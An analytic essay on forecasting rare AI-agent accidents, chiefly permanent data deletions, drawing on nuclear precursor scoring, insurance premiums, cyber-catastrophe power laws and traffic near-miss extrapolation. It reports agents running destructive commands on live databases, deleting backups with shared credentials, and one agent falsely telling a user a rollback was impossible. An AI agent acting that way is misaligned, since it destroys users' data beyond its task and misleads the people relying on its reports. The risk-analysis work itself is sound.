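The two causes can also be linked through the user. Someone who gives an agent unlimited access may also be someone who doesn't test backups. Suppose, using invented figures, that careful and careless users each start half of all runs. For careful users, agents make a damaging deletion in 1% of runs and backups fail 2% of the time. For careless users, the rates are 4% and 50%. The average rates are 2.5% for deletions and 26% for backup failures, and multiplying them gives a loss in 0.65% of runs. The actual rate in this example is 1.01%, because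 most deletions happen to the users with bad backups.

A survey of everyone's backups would therefore underestimate the losses by more than a third. Measuring q only among the accidents avoids this error. In the example, about 40% of the deletions are permanent.

### Grouping accidents by mechanism

The premise that minor and severe accidents have the same causes holds best when the same mistake happens under different safeguards. For example, two companies might give the same agent the same access, and in both it might run a delete command on the wrong database. One company keeps a backup in an account that the agent can't reach, and the other has no backup. The first company restores its data and the second loses it permanently, but both accidents are equally good evidence of how often agents run that command on the wrong database.

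We can't use deleted files to forecast wrongly sent payments. An agent that pays the wrong supplier may have misread an invoice or confused two accounts, and these mistakes have little to do with folders or servers. The barriers also differ, because money can't be restored from a backup. Recovery depends on whether the bank can stop the payment or the recipient will return it. Neither the rate of deletions nor their q applies to payments.

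Deletions and wrong payments could still share a system factor. If a new version of a model is quicker to act without asking, both might increase. A jump in deletions after an update would then be a good reason to check the payments, but it wouldn't be enough to predict how many wrong payments to expect.

Forecasters should therefore pool accidents by mechanism, not by how severe they seemed. Accidents share a mechanism if the agent made the same kind of error, took the same kind of action as a result, and faced the same kinds of barrier. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* repeats an example in which two accidents involved the same self-driving vehicle and caused similar harm, but one resulted from unexpected braking and the other from a misidentified stop sign. A database sorted by harm would group them together, although fixing one problem would not fix the other.

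Among the agent accidents, the rule would group PocketOS with the personal website that Claude Opus 5 wiped, because in both cases the agent ran a destructive command on a live database while working on something else. The PocketOS accident was a crisis for the company and its customers, whereas the website's developer mostly lost some time.

Pooling this way leaves fewer accidents in each group. Splitting 40 deletions into four equal groups raises the standard error from about 16% of the count to about 32%. The larger error is acceptable when the groups face different barriers, because a single q would then be wrong for all of them. Keeping two mechanisms together loses little accuracy if they face the same barriers and people aren't shifting their use of agents from one to the other.

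## Estimating a rare accident from the steps that lead to it

Grouping accidents by mechanism gives a usable count of damaging actions, but the forecast still needs q. Estimating q from the same accidents doesn't work, because the restored accidents then cancel out, as in the invented example, and only the count of losses remains.

### Why the restored accidents cancel out

Recording more restored accidents would not improve the forecast. Suppose the collection held 360 of them instead of 36, but still only 4 losses. The estimated rate of deletions would be about nine times higher and the estimated q about nine times lower, so the forecast would still be 4 losses, with a standard error of about 50%. If deletions happen independently and each has the same chance q of being permanent, the number of restored accidents and the number of losses are statistically independent. We therefore can't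 use one to estimate the other unless we already know something about q.

An outside estimate of q changes this. If other evidence put q at 10%, with a standard error of 20% of that value, the forecast from 40 deletions would again be 4 losses, but its standard error would be about 26% of the forecast. The evidence could come from a model of the barriers, drills in which a company practises restoring its data, or audits of people's backups.

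Insurers are considering a similar approach. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that loss records will always lag behind agents that change every few months. It recommends that insurers use performance test results in place of some of the missing loss data. It also suggests chaos testing, in which engineers deliberately break part of a system to see whether the rest keeps working. Engineers could measure q this way by deleting a copy of a live database and then trying to recover it.

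### How nuclear regulators score an event

Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has estimated the equivalent of q from sources other than the accident record. Severe core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and starts to fail, was too rare for the NRC to estimate its frequency by counting cases. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 had estimated that frequency by tracing imagined failures through a plant, and in 1978 a review committee recommended that the NRC analyse real events in the same way. The Accident Sequence Precursor program began the next summer, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island (Sattison, 2004, in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*).

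A precursor is an event that completes part of the path to a worse accident. Analysts count the barriers that failed in the event as failed, then calculate the chance that the remaining ones would have failed too. NRC's *Retrospective PRA*, a set of lecture slides, defines the result as the probability of core damage given the event. This conditional probability is the reactor equivalent of q for deletions.

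In an example with invented figures, a plant loses its main feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor. Emergency pumps should take over, but they fail 1 time in 1,000. If the pumps fail, operators can try another way of cooling the core, which fails 1 time in 10. Multiplying the two chances gives the event a score of 1 in 10,000. If the emergency pumps were broken that day, the analyst sets their chance of failure to 1, and the score rises to 1 in 10.

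Analysts also score barriers found broken when nothing else had gone wrong. If a plant loses its feedwater about once a year and its emergency pumps were out of order for 36 days, it had roughly a 1 in 10 chance of needing the pumps in that time. Multiplying this by the 1 in 10 chance that the other cooling fails gives a score of 1 in 100.

The estimated frequency of core damage is then

core damage frequency ≈ sum of the conditional probabilities ÷ reactor-years

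where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, derive this from a full risk model. The model adds up every possible path to core damage, multiplying the chance that its first step happens by the chance that the rest follows. In the precursor method, the first steps that really happened replace the modelled chance of each first step.

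### The estimate of 1982

Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, produced the program's first estimate. They screened about 19,400 reports from US plants for 1969 to 1979, reviewed 529 in detail and kept 169 as precursors. They estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years.

Three events account for most of this estimate. Three Mile Island scored 1 because the core was damaged. The NRC slides give a score of 0.4 for a cable fire at Browns Ferry in 1975 and 0.3 for an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in 1978. The three scores add up to 1.7. Dividing that by the roughly 500 reactor-years that US plants had completed gives 3.4 per 1,000, well inside the published range. The other 166 precursors add little to the total. A forecast for agents could depend just as heavily on a few deletions that would have been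 permanent without one weak barrier.

The second study covered 1980 and 1981 and estimated the frequency at 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years, down by a factor of 14 from the 2.3 per 1,000 that Sattison gives for the first study. He attributes the fall to more reliable systems, extra protective features and weaker links between failures. Analysts had also revised their methods after criticism of the first report, which may explain part of the fall.

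Later experience suggests that much of it was. Wheatley and colleagues count about 3,440 reactor-years at US plants from 1980 onwards, and none of the five core damage accidents they list worldwide happened at a US plant in that time. We would expect about eight at a rate of 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years. Their own precursor estimate for the period is 0.06 per 1,000, which would mean 0.2 accidents. The absence of accidents fits that estimate, but it would also be unsurprising if the true rate were several times that estimate.

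A single event's score can change far more than the total. In 1977 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost some of its feedwater, a relief valve stuck open, and the operators did not realise it was open. Much the same happened at Three Mile Island two years later. Analysts scored the Davis-Besse event at 0.07 in about 1982, and the NRC slides now list it at about 0.001, a seventyfold reduction.

The method can miss a weak barrier until somebody has seen it fail. Before Three Mile Island, nobody had scored the chance that operators would miss the signs of a stuck valve. The National Academies' *Understanding Accident Precursors* notes that few reactor engineers, if any, would have believed this could happen. Similarly, before the Replit accident, few people would have thought to include the chance that an agent wrongly tells its user that a rollback is impossible.

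### Objections to adding up the scores

Vicki Bier, Lee Abramson, and Roger Cooke with Louis Goossens have proposed alternatives to the simple sum. In *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, Bier and Yi (1995) used simulations to compare several such estimators. They consider precursors useful where accidents are scarce, so the dispute is about how to combine the scores.

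Scoring actual losses as 1 can make the estimate too high. In the invented example, suppose q is known to be 10%. If each of the 36 restored deletions scores 0.1 and each of the 4 losses scores 1, the total is 7.6, nearly twice the right answer. The 10% already covers the chance that a deletion ends in a loss, so all 40 deletions should score 0.1, including the 4 losses, for a total of 4.

The 1982 estimate has this fault, because it gives Three Mile Island a core damage probability of 1. Wheatley and colleagues object that the same circumstances would not lead to core damage every time, since the relief valve might have closed. William Cottrell, who directed the centre that did the work, wrote in the preface to Minarick and Kukielka's report that the accident accounts for about half of the estimate, so correcting the fault could at most halve it. Cottrell thought the total might be two or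 three times too low or as much as a hundred times too high, so an error of a factor of two is tolerable.

A forecast can also count the same possible accident twice. If an auditor scores every deletion by the chance that the backup was broken, and every broken backup by the chance of a deletion, both lists cover the same losses, and adding them roughly doubles the forecast. A forecaster can avoid this by scoring only the deletions and using the broken backups to estimate q.

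Dependence between barriers is harder to deal with. In a test at Turkey Point in 1974, all three emergency feedwater pumps failed to start. If each pump failed once in 100 times, multiplying their failure rates as if they were independent would predict that all three fail together only once in a million. Clogged strainers affected the emergency pumps at two other plants within 18 months. Precursors also help here, because a joint failure in a test reveals the dependence before it causes an accident. About 30% of US precursors between 2000 and 2010 involved something the NRC's risk models had not captured, according to Wheatley and colleagues.

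The choice of events is partly a matter of judgement, and Cottrell concedes in the preface that not all specialists would agree with it. The rules for selecting events have also changed several times, so Sattison warns against reading an overall trend into the results. Taylor (1992), in *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident*, replies that a few very serious events dominate the 1970s and that nothing similar happened in the 1980s. Changes in reporting rules are unlikely to have hidden an event as serious as the Browns Ferry fire.

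That reply depends on nearly complete reporting. US law requires nuclear plants to report such events, and NRC inspectors work at every site, so analysts can select which events to study. In 2024 they received 165 reports, screened out 141 and analysed the other 24 (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). For AI agents, much of the selection happens before analysts see any reports, when someone decides whether to publish an accident.

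### What the insurers' premiums implied

Insurers had to price nuclear accidents before anyone had analysed precursors, and their premiums imply an accident frequency. Wood (1981), in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, describes how Herbert Denenberg, a Pennsylvania insurance commissioner, calculated this frequency in 1973. Insurers charged $1,000 a year for each $1 million of cover in the top layer, and about 58% of this was available to pay claims. An insurer with $580 a year for claims breaks even if it pays out $1 million about once in 1,700 years.

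Denenberg made the calculation for a licensing hearing on the Three Mile Island plant. The plant had its accident six years later, and claims came to $25 million. Wood calculates that the premiums implied one accident of that size in about 1,060 reactor-years, while the *Reactor Safety Study* implied one in 33,000. The accident happened after about 500 reactor-years.

In a better-known comparison, the insurers' figure is 1 serious incident in 400 reactor-years, and the government study's is 1 in 20,000. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) takes the insurers' figure from a 1981 report that Chernick and colleagues wrote for the NRC, and concludes that the insurers were more accurate. The chance of at least one such accident in the first 500 reactor-years would have been 2.5% if the true rate were 1 in 20,000, and 71% if it were 1 in 400.

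The comparison isn't entirely clear because the 1 in 400 figure may include accidents much milder than core damage. The property policies that Chernick and colleagues examined covered radioactive contamination and most other physical damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also cites the NRC's 1992 analysis as confirmation, but that analysis is Taylor's report, which doesn't mention the insurers and describes the absolute level of its estimates as very uncertain.

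| Basis of the estimate | One serious accident per |
|---|---|
| *Reactor Safety Study*, 1975 | 20,000 reactor-years |
| Insurance premiums, as inferred in 1981 | 400 reactor-years |
| US precursors, 1969–1979, including Three Mile Island | 220 to 590 reactor-years |
| US precursors, 1980–1981 | 6,250 reactor-years |
| US precursors from 1980 onwards (Wheatley and colleagues) | about 17,000 reactor-years |
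| Five actual core damage accidents worldwide | 3,000 reactor-years |

The insurers seem to have been roughly right about the reactors of the 1970s. The estimate from precursors supports them, although less strongly than the table suggests, because Three Mile Island makes up half of it. Without that accident, the range would be about 1 in 440 to 1 in 1,200, still far above the government's figure. After the improvements of the 1980s, US plants may have reached the rate the *Reactor Safety Study* had already claimed for them.

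Wood suggests that the study erred because a model can include only the paths to an accident that its builders think of, and every omission lowers the estimated risk. Insurers did not have to list the paths, and they stood to lose money if they underestimated the risk. Their premiums may have overstated it instead, because an insurer can charge extra for covering an unfamiliar risk.

A model of an agent's barriers could be too optimistic for the same reason as the government's study, and there is little to check it against. Trout and colleagues report that most of the risk from agents falls under ordinary insurance policies whose premiums don't account for it. As a result, nobody can yet infer q from premiums the way Denenberg did.

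### A barrier calculation for agents

Suppose audits and drills at many companies produce these invented figures. In 90% of deletions, there is a backup that whatever deleted the data could not reach. Of those backups, 90% can be restored. Somebody finds 95% of the restorable backups before the provider discards them. The chance of recovery is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.77, so q is about 0.23.

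We can estimate the number of permanent losses from the 36 restored accidents, without relying on the 4 reported losses. If those 36 are 77% of all deletions, there were about 47 deletions, and about 11 were permanent. The collection contains only 4 permanent losses, so about 7 seem to be missing.

Chance is a possible but unlikely explanation. If q were 0.23, a complete record of 40 deletions would contain 4 or fewer losses only about 3% of the time. Some losses may never have entered the collection, in which case the higher forecast is better. Alternatively, somebody may have labelled partial recoveries as restored.

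The model may also leave out ways of recovering data, because it includes only planned backups and not lucky rescues like those at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club. If such rescues succeed in 57% of the cases where planned backups fail, q falls from 0.23 to 0.10 and the gap disappears. For companies whose hosts keep no hidden copies, the forecast would still be 0.23.

Multiplying the three figures is correct if each describes only the cases that passed the previous step. If the auditors instead measured each one across all companies, the failures may overlap, because they may be concentrated in the same careless companies. q would be 0.10 if the 10% of companies with no backup out of reach also accounted for all the other failures, and 0.25 if no company had more than one failure. So q lies between 0.10 and 0.25, however much the failures overlap.

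A forecaster who can't explain the gap might combine the two estimates. Johnson and Rasmuson (1996), in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, developed a Bayesian method for estimating core damage from precursors, which updates a prior estimate with data. Here the barrier model could supply the prior. If we give it as much weight as 20 earlier accidents, it contributes 4.6 losses. Adding the 4 losses among 40 reported deletions gives 8.6 losses in 60 accidents, so q is about 0.14. The weight of 20 is a judgement. The combined figure will be too low if the collection is missing losses.

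### One credential for the data and the backups

Overlapping failures raised the estimated chance of recovering the data in the calculation above because every step had to work, but they greatly lower that chance when a company relies on several backups and needs only one to work.

Suppose a company keeps two backups and each fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail in 1% of accidents. But suppose that in 5% of accidents the agent is using a credential, such as an access key, that can delete the live data and both backups, and that it does delete all three. With c for the share of accidents in which this happens and p for the chance that one backup fails otherwise,

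q = c + (1 − c) × p²

This gives 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. The shared credential makes permanent loss six times as likely and accounts for five of every six losses. Engineers call c a common-cause term because one cause defeats several barriers at once. The risk model for the pumps at Turkey Point needed a similar term.

Adding a third backup under the same credential lowers q only from 6.0% to 5.1%. Moving one of the two existing backups to an account that the credential can't reach cuts q to about 1.5%. In a model without the common-cause term, the third backup would seem worth adding, because the estimated risk would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

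The 5% is invented, and the real figure could be much higher. The agent's action also damaged backup copies in two of the six probable agent accidents, so an estimate of zero would be unreasonable. A company can often find its own figure by checking what each agent's credentials allow it to delete.

### When every accident was restored

Many companies will have a few restored accidents and no losses. An estimate of zero for q would be too optimistic, but the accidents do limit how large q can be. If n accidents happen independently and each has the same q, the chance that all of them end in recovery is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on q with 95% confidence:

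q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 36 restored accidents and no losses, the bound is about 8%. For a company with 12 restored accidents and no losses, the exact bound is 22%, and the approximation gives 25%. To show that q is below 1%, a company would need about 300 accidents in a row without a loss.

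People tend to infer too much from a clean record. Wood describes analysts who took 500 reactor-years without a catastrophe as evidence that the rate was at most 1 in 500 reactor-years. But if the true rate were 1 in 300, there would still be a 19% chance of 500 clean years. The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound at 1 in 167.

The upper bound should not serve as the forecast, because q could be far below it. *Estimating rate of occurrence of rare events with empirical bayes* notes that the usual substitutes for an estimate of zero can be too cautious, and recommends pooling data from different hazards. Pooled agent accidents would need to have similar barriers; otherwise, the shared estimate could be wrong for all of them.

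The rule also assumes that each accident is a separate test. If all 36 companies got their data back because the same host delays deletions, the accidents mostly show that the delay works. They give little evidence about what would happen if the host removed the delay or an agent found a command that bypasses it. And if companies that lose their data don't report it, 36 published recoveries put no limit on q.

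Drills avoid the problem of missing reports, because the company knows how many it ran and how each one ended. They also cost much less than accidents. Under the same assumptions, sixty successful drills would put the chance that a backup fails below 5%. But an ordinary drill restores a backup that nobody has tried to destroy, so it leaves out the common-cause term. A better drill would use a test copy of the whole system, including its backups, and let someone with the agent's credentials delete everything they can reach in that copy before anyone tries to restore it.

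## Extrapolating from small losses to large ones

The forecasts so far count unrecovered losses without estimating how much harm each one does. Estimating that harm requires the third premise, that severity follows a known pattern. Insurers test this premise by extending the pattern of past loss sizes. Road engineers instead extend the pattern of how close cars came to crashing.

### How a heavy tail behaves

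The standard model of a heavy tail is a power law:

P(loss above x) = (x/x₀)^(−a)

Here x₀ is the smallest loss the law covers and a is the tail exponent. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. Losses above $10 million are a tenth as common as losses above $1 million if a is 1, and a hundredth as common if a is 2.

The exponent also determines whether the losses have a finite average. If the smallest loss is $1,000, we can sort the losses into bands of $1,000 to $10,000, $10,000 to $100,000 and so on. When a is 1, each band contains a tenth as many losses as the band below it, but those losses are ten times as large, so every band adds the same amount to the average. Because the bands never end, the average is infinite. It is also infinite when a is below 1, since each band then adds more than the one below it. When a is above 1, each band adds less, and the average is a × x₀/(a − 1). The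 variance depends on the squares of the losses, which grow a hundredfold from one band to the next, so it is finite only if a is above 2.

Real losses have a limit, because an agent can't destroy more than exists. But if the exponent a is below 1, the average loss depends mostly on where that limit is. With a at 0.74 and a smallest loss of $1,000, the average is about $137,000 if losses are capped at $1 billion and $251,000 if they are capped at $10 billion. Someone whose largest recorded loss is $1 million has no evidence for choosing between those limits.

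The average of past losses can mislead even when the true average is finite. If a is 1.1, the true average is $11,000, and about 70% of it comes from the one loss in 40 that exceeds $28,600. A sample of 40 losses has a 36% chance of containing no losses that large, and its average would then be around $3,200.

### Losses above a threshold

Small losses rarely follow a power law, so analysts often fit a curve only to losses above some threshold u. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that, for a broad class of distributions, the losses above a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

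P(loss above x, given that it is above u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

The parameter β sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the far tail is a power law with a = 1/ξ, so the average is finite only if ξ is below 1. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, which is thin. If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible loss.

Raising the threshold excludes losses that may be too small for the formula to fit, but leaves fewer losses for estimating a. For a pure power law, the standard error of a is roughly a divided by the square root of the number of losses kept, which is 16% of a for 40 losses and 50% for 4. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation* (2025) warns that arbitrary thresholds can bias estimates of road crashes, and estimates the threshold from the data instead.

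Power laws are also hard to distinguish from lognormal distributions, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. A lognormal always has a finite average and variance. Suppose one loss in ten exceeds $22,500 and one in a hundred exceeds about $500,000. A power law with an exponent of 0.74 and a lognormal can both fit these figures, but they give different estimates for losses that nobody has seen yet. The loss exceeded in one accident in 10,000 is $254 million under the power law and $32 million under the lognormal. For one in a million, the figures are $128 billion and $695 million. A few dozen accidents, or even a few hundred, aren't enough to determine which distribution is right.

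### Cyber kittens

*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) uses small incidents to estimate how often very large ones happen. A cyber catastrophe, or "cat", is an incident that hits many organisations at once and costs at least $1 billion. An earlier dataset lists 24 in 30 years, but only six in the past decade, which is too few to fit a curve. "Kittens" are incidents that hit at least two organisations and cost less than $1 billion. The study assumes that cats and kittens come from the same distribution.

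The researchers used Google's Gemini model to process cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and identify those that belonged to a shared incident. They found more than 150 small shared incidents, or "kittens", as well as the period's four known catastrophes: MOVEit, Change Healthcare, CDK Global and CrowdStrike. They checked 600 claims by hand and found four errors.

The claims don't show the full cost of an incident, because an insurer doesn't cover the part of a loss below the deductible or above the policy limit. Henderson and colleagues therefore used the number of organisations that claimed as a stand-in for the loss, and gave more weight to claims from years with fewer claims.

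To test whether a power law was plausible, the researchers fitted one to the victim counts and generated artificial datasets from it. They then checked how often an artificial dataset matched its own fitted power law less closely than the real data matched its fit. This happened 52% of the time, and a power law is usually considered plausible if the figure is above 10%. When they repeated the test on 10,000 random resamples of the incidents, the average was 41%. These results show that a power law is possible but don't establish that it is right. A lognormal and a power law with a cutoff both fitted slightly, but not significantly, better. The researchers kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case.

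The table shows how long they would expect to wait for an incident of each size, measured against MOVEit, the largest in their data.

| Size compared with MOVEit | Average wait (years) | Standard deviation across resamples (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Same size | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| 10 times | 27.8 | 40.2 |
| 100 times | 206 | 621 |
| 250 times | 474 | 1,904 |
| 1,000 times | 906 | 4,486 |

Assuming MOVEit caused a $2 billion loss, they estimate that a $200 billion incident will happen about once every 206 years. They find this encouraging compared with natural disasters, five of which each cost more than $100 billion in the past 20 years.

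The 206-year estimate is very uncertain and probably understates the risk. The standard deviation is three times the average, and averaging waiting times gives the most weight to the fits with the longest waits. Suppose two equally credible fits give waits of 50 and 450 years. The average wait is 250 years, but the average yearly chance is 1.1%, or about one in 90. The figure for 1,000 times also looks too low. If every row averages the same power-law fits, each tenfold increase in size should multiply the wait by at least as much as the previous one did. But the wait grows 7.4-fold from 10 to 100 times and only 4.4-fold from 100 to 1,000 times.

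According to the study's summary, the probability of exceeding a given size drops five- to sevenfold for each tenfold increase in size. The summary doesn't specify that this is the probability of exceedance, but the paper's arithmetic implies it. The fitted exponent of 1.74 describes the density, meaning how common incidents of about a given size are, so the exponent a for exceeding a size is one less, or 0.74. The paper's formula for the drop uses 10 to the power −1.74, but its answer of 0.183 is correct only for −0.74. A five- to sevenfold drop means that a is between 0.70 and 0.85.

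An exponent in that range means the average loss is infinite unless something limits how large a loss can be, which weakens the reassuring conclusion. A $200 billion incident every 206 years costs about $1 billion a year on average. Under the same law, each larger band of incidents adds more to the yearly cost than the band below it, up to that limit.

### Whether small and large losses share a distribution

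Some of the evidence supports the assumption that catastrophes and smaller incidents follow the same pattern. All four catastrophes were among the ten incidents with the most victims, as we would expect if they differed from the smaller incidents only in size. But there were only four, and a curve fitted mostly to smaller incidents would look much the same if catastrophes followed a different pattern.

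The historical record fits the forecast less well. The study predicts an incident ten times the size of MOVEit about once in 28 years. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, as in the earlier dataset, there were nine such incidents between 1998 and 2026. Henderson and colleagues reply that 82% of the total losses fell between 1998 and 2004, and that only one incident since 2005 was ten times as large as CrowdStrike's $1.7 billion. This is a fair defence of the forecast for today, but it also means the pattern of losses changed within 30 years.

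Victim counts may also have a different tail from losses. The study cites evidence that the loss per record falls as data breaches get larger. If losses grow only as the 0.7 power of the number of victims, the tail exponent for losses is 0.74/0.7, or about 1.06, so the average loss is finite.

The figure of 0.74 has limited use for agents. The study covers incidents with at least two victims, many of them attacks, while most reported agent accidents affected one company. The figure might roughly describe a faulty model update that makes agents at hundreds of companies delete data in the same week, but it doesn't describe the sizes of separate deletions.

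A threshold can also separate small losses from large ones. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models an AI system with a control parameter, such as its computing power or independence. The system stays in a safe state and causes no loss while the parameter is below a critical value, but it jumps to a different state, where the loss can be enormous, when the parameter rises above that value. If the parameter varies at random and has always been below the critical value, past data include none of these large losses.

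Perrier's paper is short and theoretical, with no data, and its main theorem has a flaw. The theorem first assumes that the distance past the threshold needed to produce a loss shrinks to zero as the loss grows, but then uses a formula in which that distance increases. A thin-tailed parameter can produce a power-law tail in losses if the loss is greatest just past the threshold, but if the loss grows as a power of the distance, the parameter must have a power-law tail itself.

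The warning about past data holds in either case. If a company widens its agent's access until one credential also gives access to the backups, no curve fitted to the small losses from earlier deletions would predict how much the next one could destroy.

### Whether the worst AI losses are growing

Estimating the tail exponent for agent accidents requires loss amounts, but public collections contain few. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed 1,498 incidents from a tracker run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The tracker rates severity on ordered scales, which rank incidents without measuring how much worse one is than another, so nobody can fit an exponent to the ratings. The self-driving vehicle incidents in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) would also be hard to extrapolate from, because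 96% of those rated were negligible or minor and only three were "substantial".

*RiskNet* (2026) fits a power law to the number of news reports about each of more than 54,000 AI incidents. Press attention is a poor measure of harm. For example, the deletion of a television season, which probably involved no AI, received far more coverage than most real agent accidents.

Trout and colleagues argue that the worst AI losses are growing, even though incidents seem to be getting rarer relative to use. Their example from 2022 is an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. In 2025 Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over false claims in its AI search feature. The company says those claims cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. By 2026 lawsuits over deaths were increasing, and Trout and colleagues expect that each could settle for millions or tens of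 millions.

These cases show that AI can now be involved in much costlier disputes than in 2022, but they are weak evidence that the tail has become heavier. The largest loss tends to grow with the number of incidents, even if no incident is more dangerous than before. With an exponent of 0.74, ten times as many incidents would typically produce a largest loss about 22 times as big. A better test would be whether the share of incidents above a fixed amount, such as $1 million, is rising. None of the three examples is an agent accident, and the figures for the last two are based on sums that people claimed or might win.

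MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* offers little support. The only increase in severity it highlights over the past seven years is in toxic and malicious content, which has little to do with deleted data.

Trout and colleagues' reasons for expecting larger losses are more convincing than their examples. People give agents more consequential work as the agents become more capable, but reliability improves more slowly than capability. Three companies also supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. Trout and colleagues conclude only that the losses "could become" heavy-tailed if nobody makes much effort to control them. This prediction is reasonable, but it doesn't give forecasters the tail exponent they would need to extrapolate from small losses to large ones.

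### Extrapolating closeness instead of size

Road engineers can forecast serious accidents without knowing what past accidents cost, by measuring how close ordinary traffic comes to a collision and extrapolating to the point where the cars touch. The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest or smallest values in a data set. The generalized Pareto distribution comes from the same theory.

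Praprut Songchitruksa and Andrew Tarko published an early version in 2006. Their longer account, *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, describes filming traffic at Indiana intersections with traffic lights, for eight hours at each. They measured the time between one car leaving a spot and a second car on a crossing path reaching it. A gap of two seconds is a near miss, and a gap of zero or less is a collision.

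For each of 12 intersections, they took the one to three shortest gaps from every quarter of an hour and fitted an extreme value distribution to them. They used it to calculate how often a gap would reach zero, then scaled the result up to four years. They tested these estimates against police records of crashes from 1997 to 2000, which they hadn't used in the fit. The table shows five of the 12 intersections.

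| Intersection | Crashes in four years | Forecast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87906 | 6 | 6.5 | 0 to 169 |
| 87909 | 7 | 9.6 | 0 to 657 |
| 97901 | 18 | 36 | 0 to 850 |
| 97903 | 7 | 387 | 4 to 1,981 |
| 97905 | 7 | 0 | 0 to 0 |

The real count fell within the 95% interval at nine of the 12 intersections, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because most of the intervals are so wide that almost any count would have fallen within them. Even the forecast of 387 crashes counts as a success, since its interval starts at 4. Without that intersection, forecasts and crashes had a correlation of 0.93, which Songchitruksa and Tarko call very promising. But leaving out the intersection with 18 crashes as well lowers the correlation to about 0.64.

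The two worst forecasts failed for different reasons. At intersection 97903, traffic often backed up across the junction, and cars crawling through the queue left gaps as short as those left by drivers who run red lights, but much less likely to end in a crash. At intersection 97905, the fitted curve had a negative ξ, which implies a shortest possible gap. The model forecast that the closest call in four years would have a gap of about 1.8 seconds, but the intersection had seven crashes.

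More data would help narrow the wide intervals. In *Innovative non-crash-based safety estimation*, Songchitruksa found through simulations that a few weeks of filming would give intervals comparable to those from three years of crash records. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* (2014) applied the method to 4,189 lane changes on 29 stretches of motorway and also found large variances in the estimated number of crashes. Researchers still use the method. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) extrapolates the time to collision in simulated traffic and cites studies in which the approach predicted crashes better than regression.

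*Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) explains that the method assumes the process behaves smoothly enough to infer unobserved gaps from observed ones. More data would not help if this assumption is false. For example, if drivers brake hard in the last half-second, a two-second gap is weak evidence about the chance of a collision.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried the same idea on language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each of many prompts, they estimated the probability that a model gives a harmful answer, even if it usually refuses. They took the ten highest probabilities, fitted a straight line to them on a suitable scale, and extended it to predict the probability for the riskiest prompt in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

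The method works less well when the larger set contains a rare kind of prompt that the smaller one lacks. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested it on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models. The paper proposes training models so that their worst failures follow the line. Such training reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but it requires access to the model, which most companies that use agents don't have.

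### The margin in an agent accident

To apply the road method to agents, we need a measure that shrinks towards zero as an accident approaches permanent loss. One candidate is the number of barriers left, which was one at DataTalks.Club and apparently zero for the 48,000 files. This number is easy to understand but too coarse to extrapolate from, because most accidents will have zero, one or two barriers left. It also counts a tested backup the same as a forgotten one. The barrier calculation in the previous section uses the same information better because it gives each barrier its own chance of failure.

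Time is a better candidate. Under Railway's 48-hour delay, a customer who notices a deletion after 40 hours has eight hours left to restore the data. Railway could record the time left in every restored deletion and use it to estimate how often customers will notice too late.

The share of deletions still unnoticed after a given time depends on the shape of the tail. Suppose customers notice 90% of deletions within 12 hours and 99% within 24. If the tail is exponential, every further 12 hours divides the unnoticed share by ten, so one deletion in 10,000 is still unnoticed after 48 hours. If it is a power law, each doubling of the time divides the share by ten, so one in 1,000 is still unnoticed. The power law may be closer to the truth for files that people rarely open. A company would notice a deleted customer database within minutes, but a lecturer might not notice that last year's notes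 are gone until the course starts again.

This margin also covers only one way a loss can become permanent. When the PocketOS agent deleted the database, its command had no delay, so the margin went from unlimited to zero in one step. An agent that deletes the backups along with the data causes the same kind of jump. A smooth curve fitted to late discoveries can't predict either jump, just as a curve fitted to cars in a queue couldn't predict crashes at 97903. A forecaster would have to estimate these jumps separately.

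A third candidate is the probability that the agent does something destructive. Engineers could copy the state of a system just before an accident, run the agent from that point a thousand times and count how often it deletes the data. They could do the same for tasks in which nothing went wrong, and extrapolate from the riskiest ones, as Jones and colleagues do with prompts. This would help forecast the rate of damaging actions, but not q, because the agent's behaviour doesn't determine whether a separate backup works.

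### Irreversible does not mean large

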